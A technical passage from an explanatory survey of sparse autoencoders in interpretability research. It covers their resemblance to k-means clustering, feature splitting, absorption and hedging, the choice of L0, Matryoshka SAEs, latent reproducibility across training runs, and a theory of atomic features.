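They also work out the shape of the regions for TopK SAEs. The clusters of k-means form a Voronoi diagram, in which each center's region contains all the points nearer to it than to any other center. A power diagram is a weighted version that subtracts a number αᵢ from the squared distance to center i, so increasing αᵢ enlarges that center's region. In a TopK SAE, the centers are the encoder weights eᵢ, with αᵢ = 2bᵢ + ‖eᵢ‖². An activation switches on the k latents for which this adjusted distance is smallest. Activations that switch on the same k latents form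 a region, whose center is the average of those latents' encoder weights. In the example above, an algorithm with six separate clusters could place its six centers independently, while the SAE's six centers are determined by the encoder weights of its four latents.

Given so many regions, an SAE could in principle reconstruct activations more accurately than it does. Budd and colleagues compare it with the best possible piecewise affine autoencoder, which can use different decoder directions in every region. For a given set of regions, this autoencoder starts from the average activation in each region, as k-means does. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which that region's activations vary most, and corrects the average along them. It includes a direction only if the variance along it exceeds the sparsity penalty λ, so regions with more complicated data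 get more directions.

An SAE is a type of piecewise affine autoencoder, so its error can't be lower than that of the best piecewise affine autoencoder. Budd and colleagues ran a small test on 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters. TopK SAEs had a lower error than k-means but a higher error than k-means with a single local PCA direction. This agrees with the theory, though the test data were much simpler than a language model's activations.

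The more accurate autoencoder would be of little use for interpretation, because the third entry of its code might measure formality in one region and the size of a number in another. A researcher would need a separate dictionary for each region. An SAE gives up some accuracy so that latent 3 adds the same direction wherever it is active. This consistency is its main advantage over a collection of local descriptions, but it comes from the SAE's architecture and holds whether or not the language model reuses its own directions in this way.

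Every clustering algorithm is better at finding some shapes of group than others. K-means does best with round groups of similar size and will cut a long, thin group in two. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ask whether SAEs likewise favor some kinds of concepts over others that the model relies on. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent is active when eᵢ · x + bᵢ is above a threshold, so it is active only on one side of a flat boundary. If a model represented temperature along a single direction, such a latent could mark everything above 30 degrees, but no single latent could mark only the range from 15 to 20.

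### How much does one cluster explain?

An informal test on Pythia-70M, a very small language model whose activations have 512 entries, shows that an SAE's accurate reconstructions are weak evidence for sparse features. The test compared published SAEs at two layers with k-means, which was given about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters to match the number of latents.

On Pythia, k-means explained between 72% and 87% of the variance, about as much as SAEs of the original ReLU design but less than newer designs, which often exceeded 90%. In a similar check on GPT-2, k-means with 3,072 clusters explained about 87%, and a TopK SAE with 32 active latents explained 95%. The Pythia figures for k-means are corrected ones. The first version used a different definition of explained variance and reported values as high as 90%.

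K-means achieves this with very little information. A label for one of 16,384 clusters carries 14 bits, while a typical SAE code contains dozens of latents and a strength for each. If the 512 entries were independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, 14 bits could account for only about 4% of the variance. K-means accounts for more than that, so the activations must have structure. That structure could be clusters or sparse features, but k-means would also do well if most of the variance lay along a few directions.

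The result isn't evidence against SAEs either. On a logarithmic plot, the figures for k-means and the SAEs lie roughly on a straight line, so k-means seems to follow the same trend as the SAEs, at the point where only one latent is active. Explained variance may also miss part of what SAEs add. The comparison of Qwen SAEs with 80 and 160 active latents showed that a code can preserve noticeably more of what the model needs for its predictions while explained variance hardly changes. The Pythia test didn't measure how well the model predicts text from the cluster centers.

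Clusters can be as easy to label as latents. With only 64 clusters, k-means on a million activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all scaled to the same length, produced groups such as place names and drug codes. With 2,048 clusters, it separated "in" after a verb from "in" at the start of a sentence and "in" in medical text, much as an SAE separates different uses of the apostrophe. A language model could tell 20 examples from one group apart from 20 unrelated examples about 97% of the time for clusters and 79% for SAE latents.

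That comparison was unfair to the SAE. The 20 examples for each of the 64 clusters were the best of about 161,000, while those for a typical latent were the best of only about 39, so the SAE's examples included many weak ones. Even so, the fact that people can label latents does not favor the true-basis claim over the clustering view. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues a related approach with a more elaborate algorithm.

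### What SAEs inherit from clustering

The user chooses the number of groups in k-means and, similarly, the number of latents in an SAE. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into types, and calls this a subspace clustering method. The number of latents is the number of reasoning mechanisms that the researchers expect, and the SAE's k limits how many can be active in one sentence.

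The right number of groups isn't always clear from the data. One common method is to increase the number until the error stops falling quickly. In the experiments with SAEs on points in a plane, this worked only on the easiest of four datasets. On the other three, the error's fall didn't noticeably slow at the true number of clumps, even though the clumps were easy to see on a plot.

Neither the k-means objective nor the SAE objective depends on which properties the researcher cares about. Suppose half of all activations have some property that shifts them by a distance of 1, and another property, independent of the first, shifts half of them by 4. Dividing the data by a property of this kind reduces the average squared error by a quarter of the squared distance, which is 0.25 for the first property and 4 for the second. With only two clusters, k-means will divide the data by the second property,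 even if the first is deception and the second is whether a line begins with a capital letter. An SAE can represent more properties, but its training also favors whichever ones reduce its loss most. A linear probe doesn't have this problem, since it is trained on labels for the property the researcher wants to find.

A clustering problem can also have several equally good answers. For example, four activations might lie at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with French text on the right, English on the left, law at the top and cooking at the bottom. K-means with two clusters can divide them by language or by subject, and the total squared error is 4 either way. The starting positions of the centers decide which division it finds. Language and subject are both real properties of the text, so it would be odd to ask which clustering is the true one.

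None of this refutes the true-basis claim. When data come from compact, well-separated groups, k-means can recover them, and an SAE could likewise recover true directions if the conditions for recovery held. But k-means also returns the requested number of clusters when the data are spread evenly and contain no groups. Showing that its clusters are real therefore requires evidence from outside the algorithm, and so does showing that an SAE's latents are true directions.

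### Where the analogy breaks down

In the square example, an SAE can represent both language and subject. With c = (−1, −1) and two latents, one pointing right and one pointing up, it reconstructs all four activations exactly. Both latents are active at strength 2 for French legal text, and neither is active for English recipes. A less serious ambiguity remains, because with c = (1, −1), a latent for English could replace the latent for French and the reconstruction would be just as good.

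A latent can also be barely active on one token and strongly active on another, whereas k-means treats all members of a cluster alike. Because latents vary in strength and can overlap, a latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE resembles a linear probe more than a cluster, since both compute a weighted sum of the activation's entries and compare it with a threshold. Unlike with a probe, though, nobody chose the concept that the latent detects.

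For studying a model, the most important difference is that each latent has a direction to intervene on. To remove latent i from an activation, a researcher subtracts zᵢdᵢ and leaves everything else in place. A k-means code has no parts to remove, so the obvious intervention is to replace the whole activation with a different center. In the Qwen experiment, this worked on one prompt that ended partway through a line of Java code importing a package from the "java" family. After researchers replaced the activation at the last token with one pointing toward the center of a cluster for "org", the model continued with a package from the "org" family instead. But the replacement also erased any other information in the activation about that token and its context.

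Even this difference is one of degree. Subtracting one cluster center from another gives a direction, which a researcher can add to an activation as they would a decoder direction. Some clustering methods also let a point belong to several groups, or fit a line or plane to each group instead of a single center. An SAE, however, learns one list of directions together and has to account for every activation with sparse sums of them. If the model builds its activations from such sums, an SAE, unlike k-means, has a chance of finding the directions that make them up.

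## Why do latents often miss the concept a researcher wants?

In the discussion of Google DeepMind's negative results, a researcher on the team told Marks that several faults had made SAEs look less promising, including merged concepts, feature absorption, missing features, and latents that fail to activate on many texts where they should. Most of these faults come from the training loss, which can be low even when the latents don't match the concepts a researcher has in mind.

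A latent can fail to match a concept by being active on tokens that don't belong to the concept (low precision) or inactive on tokens that do (low recall). The F1 score combines precision and recall, and equals 1 when the latent makes neither mistake.

### One concept, several latents

Suppose a model has a direction for punctuation and adds a second direction for each kind of mark, so that a comma's activation is "punctuation" plus "comma". A small SAE may have only one latent for punctuation, which will probably track punctuation in general. A larger SAE can have separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, each with a decoder direction that includes the punctuation direction. Each mark then needs one active latent instead of two, and a general punctuation latent would only add to the sparsity penalty.

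Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that feature splitting can leave a general concept without a latent, even though the model may well use that concept. Each of the more specific latents may still be easy to interpret.

The same pressure toward sparsity can also combine unrelated features into one latent. In the earlier example of ten languages and twenty subjects, an SAE with 200 spare latents could lower its L0 from two to one by giving each combination of language and subject its own latent, as k-means does. Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition and give the example of a single "red triangle" latent that replaces separate "red" and "triangle" latents. A wide SAE with a strict limit on active latents therefore becomes more like ordinary clustering and loses some of the reusable directions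 that distinguish it.

Splitting isn't always a problem. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with two latents for tokens that begin with L, one for capital L and one for lowercase. Both are easy to find, and for some purposes the pair is more useful than a single latent. To detect such pairs, they trained a probe on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. A second latent that belonged to the concept typically raised the probe's F1 score by 0.05 to 0.1, while unrelated latents added less than 0.01.

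### The missing "short"

Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent still exists but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Let p be a model's direction for "starts with S" and s its direction for "is the word *short*", where p and s are perpendicular unit vectors. Ignoring the rest of each activation, "short" has the activation p + s and every other S-word has the activation p. Suppose that "short" accounts for one in five occurrences of S-words.

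Two dictionaries reconstruct these activations exactly, as with program code and Python. An SAE could learn the decoder directions p and s and use both on "short", or it could learn p and (p + s)/√2 and use only the second on "short".

| | Separate code | Absorbed code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code for other S-words (80%) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "short" (20%) | (1, 1) | (0, √2) |
| Average L0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
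| Average L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) | 1.2 | 1.08 |

The absorbed code is sparser by either measure, so training favors it. But its "starts with S" latent no longer activates on "short" and misses 20% of the cases its label covers.

An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce the absorbed code with all its constants at zero:

z₁ = max(0, (p − s) · x)

z₂ = max(0, √2 s · x)

On the activation p, the first latent gives 1 and the second gives 0. On p + s, the second gives √2 and the first gives 1 − 1 = 0, because its weights include −s.

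The first latent's decoder direction is p in both versions. If researchers knew the model's true direction, they would find that p matches it exactly, and steering with the latent would work as expected. The only error is in when the latent is active.

Training can also move an SAE gradually from the separate code, which is correct, to the absorbed one, because the L1 penalty falls along the way. Chanin and colleagues consider encoder weights of p − δs for the first latent and a decoder direction along s + δp for the second, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The reconstruction is exact at every δ. If decoder directions have length 1, the L1 penalty on "short" is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar proof for the L1 penalty and extends the argument to TopK, where absorption frees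 one of the k places for another latent.

Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE learned the absorbed code for that pair and still recovered the other two. An imperfect dependence produced what they call partial absorption. When the more specific feature came with the general one 95% of the time, the general latent was still active on tokens that had both, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

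### Absorption in language models

First letters make a good test because the right answer is always clear and a prompt can make the model use it. Chanin and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for the first letter of a word, and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word. For each probe, they picked the SAE latent whose encoder weights pointed in the most similar direction. They did this for every Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents on the model's residual stream. No SAE's latents identified first letters as well as the probes did. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0.

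One of these SAEs had a "starts with S" latent with an F1 score of 0.81. This latent did not activate on the token "short", but a latent for the word "short" did. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe (1 would mean the same direction), about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's similarity. But the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly on this token as the "starts with S" latent usually did on S-words, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

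Removing the "short" latent's contribution damaged the model's answer far more than removing any other latent's. Chanin and colleagues then repeated the test without the part of the latent's decoder direction that lay along the probe. Removing what remained had no significant effect, so the model had been relying on the "starts with S" part.

This result is evidence both for and against the true-basis claim. The model evidently had something close to a "starts with S" direction and used it on "short", which supports the idea that such directions exist. The SAE even had a latent for that direction, but the latent's failure to fire on "short" did not show that the feature was absent.

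To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues counted only cases where the probe was correct, none of the main latents for the letter fired, and one other latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. This excludes partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents, so the true rate is probably higher. They still found absorption in every SAE they tested, including those they trained on small Qwen and Llama models, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a later token. Spelling is also an unusually strict hierarchy, since "short" always starts with S, so looser concepts may be less affected.

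### Too few latents

Narrow SAEs may have less absorption than wide ones, but they have a different fault, feature hedging, which comes from the reconstruction error and not from the sparsity penalty.

Suppose the SAE in the "short" example has only one latent to cover both p and s. If the latent's direction is p, the SAE reconstructs the other S-words exactly but leaves an error of 1 on "short", for an average of 0.20. Changing the direction to roughly 0.97p + 0.23s adds a small error on the other S-words but reduces the error on "short" enough to bring the average down to 0.15. The latent's direction now includes part of s, but the SAE still has no latent that indicates whether the word is "short".

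*Feature Hedging* describes a toy experiment with the same proportions, in which a trained latent also included the second feature at about a quarter of the strength of the first. Raising the L1 penalty did not help, because the second feature occurred only alongside the first, so mixing it in never made the latent fire more often. When two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one instead includes a negative amount of the other.

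To look for hedging in a real SAE, where the true features are unknown, the researchers added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, alongside an unexpanded copy for comparison. If the old latents had contained pieces of features that the new latents now tracked, the old latents' decoder directions should shift along those of the new latents. On Gemma 2 2B, this shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank as the SAEs grew but was still above chance at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tried. In one case they added a single latent, which came to track CSS stylesheets linked from web pages. The old latent that changed most tracked "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use.

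Adding latents to an SAE therefore replaces one problem with another. The SAE is less likely to blur related features together, but it has room for specific latents that activate in place of general ones on some inputs where the general ones should activate.

### Too few active latents

An SAE can have enough latents in total but too low an L0, the number of latents active at once. In the toy model of *Sparse but Wrong*, 11 of 50 correlated features are active on average, so an SAE limited to an L0 of 5 has to leave out more than half of the active features. It can partly compensate by mixing into each latent a little of the features that usually occur with that latent's main feature.

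At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had an error of 4.88. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, but when L0 is too low, such a plot would rank the correct SAE below the incorrect one.

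Negative mixing may be a bigger problem in a language model, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the "Harry Potter" direction. Steering with that latent would then push the model away from Harry Potter as well as toward French poetry.

A large enough penalty can also make the specific latents disappear. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this absorption too, although here the general latent replaces the specific ones. Suppose an activation contains k related concepts, such as kinds of fruit, and each contributes a shared direction plus a direction of its own with length α. If each active latent adds a penalty of λ, giving each concept its own latent adds λk to the loss and leaves no error. Using one latent for the shared direction adds only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The shared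 latent gives a lower loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. When k = 1, the shared latent doesn't reduce the penalty, so this effect doesn't arise in the "short" example.

*Sparse but Wrong* also proposes a way to look for the right L0 in a language model. If latents contain pieces of the same features, their decoder directions should overlap more, so the method is to train SAEs at many values of L0 and measure the average overlap between pairs of directions. In the toy model, the overlap was lowest at the true L0 of 11. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used only a few latents also worked best at about that L0.

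Most public SAEs have an L0 below 200, often below 100, and the advice for Gemma 3 is to use 30 to 60. But the evidence for 200 isn't decisive. The overlap sometimes stays almost flat over a wide range of L0, so it is better for ruling out very low values than for picking the best one. Chanin and colleagues had found that single latents for first letters were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best value also differed between letters, so one setting may be too low for some latents and too high for others. For rare letters like Z, the best value was the lowest L0 available.

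A higher L0 also gives researchers more latent activations to explain. At one layer, a 500-token page has 100,000 of them at an L0 of 200, compared with 20,000 at an L0 of 40.

### Latents that stay silent on similar texts

Researchers can check a latent's recall on first letters because they know how each word is spelled, but for most latents they have no such list of correct answers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested recall without one. They collected 15 passages on which a latent was active and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write 10 new passages like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it is active. The method doesn't use the latent's label, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

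Some imitated passages could still have failed to activate a latent because they were bad imitations, so people compared passages without knowing where they came from. They judged 79% of these failed imitations to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of other real passages that activated the latent.

Tian and colleagues applied the test to an SAE with a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. A researcher who looked only at the passages where these latents are active would see a clear concept and no sign that the latent misses it at least half the time.

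Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. It was higher in SAEs with a higher L0. Absorption would produce both patterns, since it is greatest in wide SAEs with a low L0, but the test doesn't identify the cause of any particular failure.

These averages probably make the SAEs look better than they are. Tian and colleagues had to exclude latents that activated too rarely to supply 15 passages or stopped responding when the passages were shortened. In the SAEs with a million latents, this removed 79% of the sample. The test also uses only texts written to resemble those that already activate the latent. A latent labeled "harmful requests" that activates only on requests about weapons could get a perfect score if the imitations, like its examples, were all about weapons.

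### What Matryoshka SAEs fix

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known remedy for absorption. They must reconstruct each activation from a small first block of latents as well as from the full list. In the "short" example, suppose the first block contains only the "starts with S" latent. The block's error on "short" is 1 if that latent is active with direction p, and 2 if it is inactive, because the block then reconstructs nothing. Full absorption would therefore raise the block's average error over all S-words from 0.2 to 0.4. Later latents can't reduce this error because the block's reconstruction doesn't include them.

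Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, in five nested blocks that started with 2,048 latents. They compared them with BatchTopK SAEs of the same size, at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs also isolated concepts better, so removing the latents for one concept did less damage to others. Most of their scores held steady or improved as the number of latents grew, while those of other designs often fell. The Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

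Hedging is probably a more serious drawback than the longer training and slightly worse reconstruction. The first block is itself a narrow SAE, so training pushes it to hedge. In the example, its best single direction is again 0.97p + 0.23s. *Feature Hedging* concludes that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, and proposes giving the inner blocks less weight in the loss. Absorption puts a negative amount of s into the general latent's encoder weights and hedging puts in a positive amount, so the two should cancel if the loss is weighted correctly.

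In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner block gave nearly perfect latents. When the specific features differed in frequency, no single weight worked for all three. The most common still leaked into the general latent, and the rarest was still partly absorbed. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each block about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one improved several scores over both standard SAEs and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but it did not eliminate leakage or absorption.

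Tian and colleagues found that every SAE design they tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, became less sensitive as it grew. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the nested structure also doesn't guarantee that the same general latents will appear in another training run.

### Which faults better training could remove

Bussmann and colleagues see their results as evidence that the faults of large SAEs are "not fundamental limitations" and come from shortsighted training objectives. That seems right for absorption. More of the same data or a better optimizer wouldn't help an SAE with an L1 penalty, because the absorbed code has the lower loss. Removing the incentive to absorb requires changing the loss or the data.

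Errors from a wrong L0 are different because the user controls that setting. The right L0 may also weaken absorption in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, since a sparser code doesn't lower their loss once they have enough active latents. In the "short" example, a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 1.2 can reconstruct everything with either the absorbed code or the separate one, so the loss favors neither. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK toy model, but they set its L0 to 2, slightly below the average of 2.14 active features implied by the frequencies they chose.

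Hedging caused by too few latents would also disappear if the SAE had one for every feature. But with the usual training losses, adding latents causes more splitting and absorption before the SAE reaches that size.

Jin and colleagues change the loss so that it includes a penalty computed over a batch of tokens. For each latent, they take the square root of the sum of its squared strengths across the batch. They then penalize the sum of these numbers for pairs of latents with similar decoder directions. In a batch of five S-words, one of them "short", the separate code has a strength of 1 on all five words for the first latent and 1 on "short" for the second, which gives √5 + √1 = 3.24. The absorbed code has a strength of 1 on the other four words for the first latent and √2 on "short" for the second, which gives √4 + √2 = 3.41. The new penalty is therefore lower for the separate code, while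 the ordinary L1 penalty is lower for the absorbed code, at 5.41 compared with 6.

The new penalty doesn't quite lead to the separate code, though. In this example, the penalty is lowest, at 3.16, for a code in which the "starts with S" latent activates on "short" at two-thirds of its normal strength, a much smaller fault than not activating at all. If "short" made up more than half of all S-words, full absorption would again have a lower penalty than the separate code. Jin and colleagues' guarantee against absorption also depends on a condition, which held for 88% of the absorption pairs they checked in trained SAEs. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead disrupts the patterns of co-occurrence in the training text, which also reduced absorption on two small models.

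All these remedies add a preference about how concepts should be organized, such as general latents before specific ones. This helps when the researcher's concept is one of the model's general features, but it can't help much if the model has no single feature for the concept. Google DeepMind's researchers raised this possibility after their SAEs did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful intent. The SAEs might have missed a feature the model had, or the model might represent many kinds of harmful request separately, with the probe adding them up. In the second case, the lack of a latent for harmful intent would not be a mistake by the SAE.

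## Do different sparse autoencoders find the same latents?

If latents were the model's own units, SAEs that start from different random weights, have different numbers of latents or train on different text should mostly find the same ones. Researchers have tried all three changes, and found that anywhere from 3% to 92% of latents match, depending on the comparison.

### Changing only the seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed, the number that determines an SAE's random starting weights.

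Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 30,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between SAEs. It finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

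By this standard, two SAEs with 131,072 latents each, trained on the output of an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Most paired latents were either very similar or nearly unrelated. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

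Many unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given only its label predicted with 87% accuracy which passages activated it. Its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents, although latents that recur in more runs have better labels on average.

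Agreement also depends on the SAE's design. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs at a similar L0, and earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs had found more than 90% of latents in common. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK makes training runs more likely to reach different solutions because latents switch on and off abruptly. In their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, agreement fell as they added latents or raised k, and rose with longer training. They doubt that absorption is the main cause of the disagreement, since absorption gets worse with longer training and a lower L0, while agreement improved with both.

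Comparing public SAEs can be misleading. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly come from their starting weights.

### What happens to the latents that don't recur?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder direction matched it with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many latents had a match in nearly all of them, a smaller group had a match in almost none, and few fell in between.

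Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their being active less often. The unstable latents also tended to track surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents.

But the decoder directions of the unstable latents, taken together, occupied a limited part of the activation space, and it was largely the same part in every run. This would happen if the activations filled a plane and each SAE represented it with a different pair of directions. In a synthetic test with known directions, SAEs recovered the right subspace but not the individual directions in it.

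Some of the disagreement may also come from stopping training too early. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70M from three random seeds at several points in training. They excluded latents that were rarely active or that matched in only one of the other two SAEs. Of the rest, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

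### Larger and smaller SAEs

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs of different sizes find the same units in a model. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the latent is novel, since it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it raises the error, the smaller SAE already represents that information, and the added latent duplicates it. Such a latent, called a reconstruction latent, has to replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents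 by their highest decoder similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE. On GPT-2, those below 0.7 were usually novel.

For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure". The closest directions in an SAE with 768 latents had similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 elsewhere to 3.29 where the "make sure" latent was active, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The same pattern held on average for the 657 latents in the larger SAE that had no close match in the smaller one.

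Stitching therefore shows that small SAEs are incomplete, as expected if a model has more features than a small SAE has latents, but not that every SAE is incomplete. The reconstruction latents count more against the true-basis claim. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, so adding latents had split concepts and also combined them, as in the earlier "red triangle" example.

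### Taking "Einstein" apart

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. In a test of 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick the latent from five options. It picked correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

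These results have two possible explanations. The SAE may have merged several of the model's features into one "Einstein" latent because the sparsity penalty is lower when one latent is active instead of four. Or the model may have a real Einstein feature whose direction lies near those for scientists and Germany because the model represents related things with similar directions. A meta-SAE would break the latent down similarly in either case. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the other 45% could include whatever is specific to Einstein.

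The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents of large SAEs are often combinations of those in smaller ones and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

### Two explanations of one activation

In the earlier example with three decoder directions, one activation had several codes, but one of them was the sparsest. Codes can also tie. Suppose that (1, 0) has the label "German", (0, 1) has "scientist" and (0.6, 0.8) has "Einstein". The activation (1.6, 0.8) has two exact codes:

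1 × German + 1 × Einstein = (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)

1.6 × German + 0.8 × scientist = (1.6, 0) + (0, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)

Both codes use two latents and have no reconstruction error. But a reader would take the first to mean that the text mentions Einstein, and the second to mean that it mentions an unnamed German scientist.

The two codes have the same reconstruction error and L0, so the choice between them depends on the encoder. An L1 penalty favors the first code, because the penalty is 2.0 for that code and 2.4 for the second. This may be one reason SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs. If so, their agreement is a poor reason to trust them, because the L1 penalty was lower for the wrong dictionary in the Python example.

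Another proposal is to choose the code that takes the fewest bits to describe, where unusual latents and unusual strengths take more bits. This usually gives a single answer, but it is still a rule the researcher has added. One would have to look at what later layers do with the token to know whether the language model treats it as "Einstein" or as "German scientist".

### The atomic theory

The strongest reply to this comes from Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg of Cornell University, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They argue that we should expect SAEs to disagree even if a model has a single true set of features, because each SAE finds only some of them.

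The theory postulates that every activation is exactly a sum, with positive strengths, of at most K directions from a fixed list of M. The list must also satisfy a condition like the restricted isometry property, which makes every K-sparse code unique, so an activation can't have two explanations as in the case above. The argument about equal explanations therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it does apply to any trained SAE whose decoder directions fail the condition.

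From this postulate, Peng and colleagues derive a uniqueness theorem. Suppose that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Then any other well-behaved dictionary that reproduces all the activations exactly faces these limits:

- It can't describe every activation with fewer than K directions.
- If it has M directions and uses at most K at a time, it is the true dictionary in a different order.
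- If it has fewer than M directions, it must use at least 2K of them on some activations.

Earlier theorems compared dictionaries of one fixed size and sparsity. This theorem also rules out alternative dictionaries that have fewer directions or use fewer at a time, except smaller dictionaries that use twice as many at a time. It does not cover dictionaries with more than M directions that use K or more at a time, such as an SAE with too many latents.

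The strengths have to vary freely because, as shown earlier, one latent can replace two features whose strengths keep a fixed ratio.

Real SAEs are smaller than M and reconstruct only approximately, so the theory needs a second result, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle. Rank the features by how often they occur in the training data. Let pᵢ be the frequency of feature i, and let T(m) be the combined frequency of all features after the m most common, roughly those for which an SAE with m latents has no room. If the SAE's loss is within a constant factor of the best possible and its L0 limit is right, it recovers every feature for which

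pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. Larger SAEs leave a smaller T(m), so they recover a longer stretch of the ranking, starting from the most common features. The proof also assumes that no feature nearly always accompanies another.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of features an SAE is guaranteed to recover grows like the square root of m, so an SAE 32 times as large is guaranteed to recover about six times as many. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as it is for words, that number barely grows until m is close to M. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

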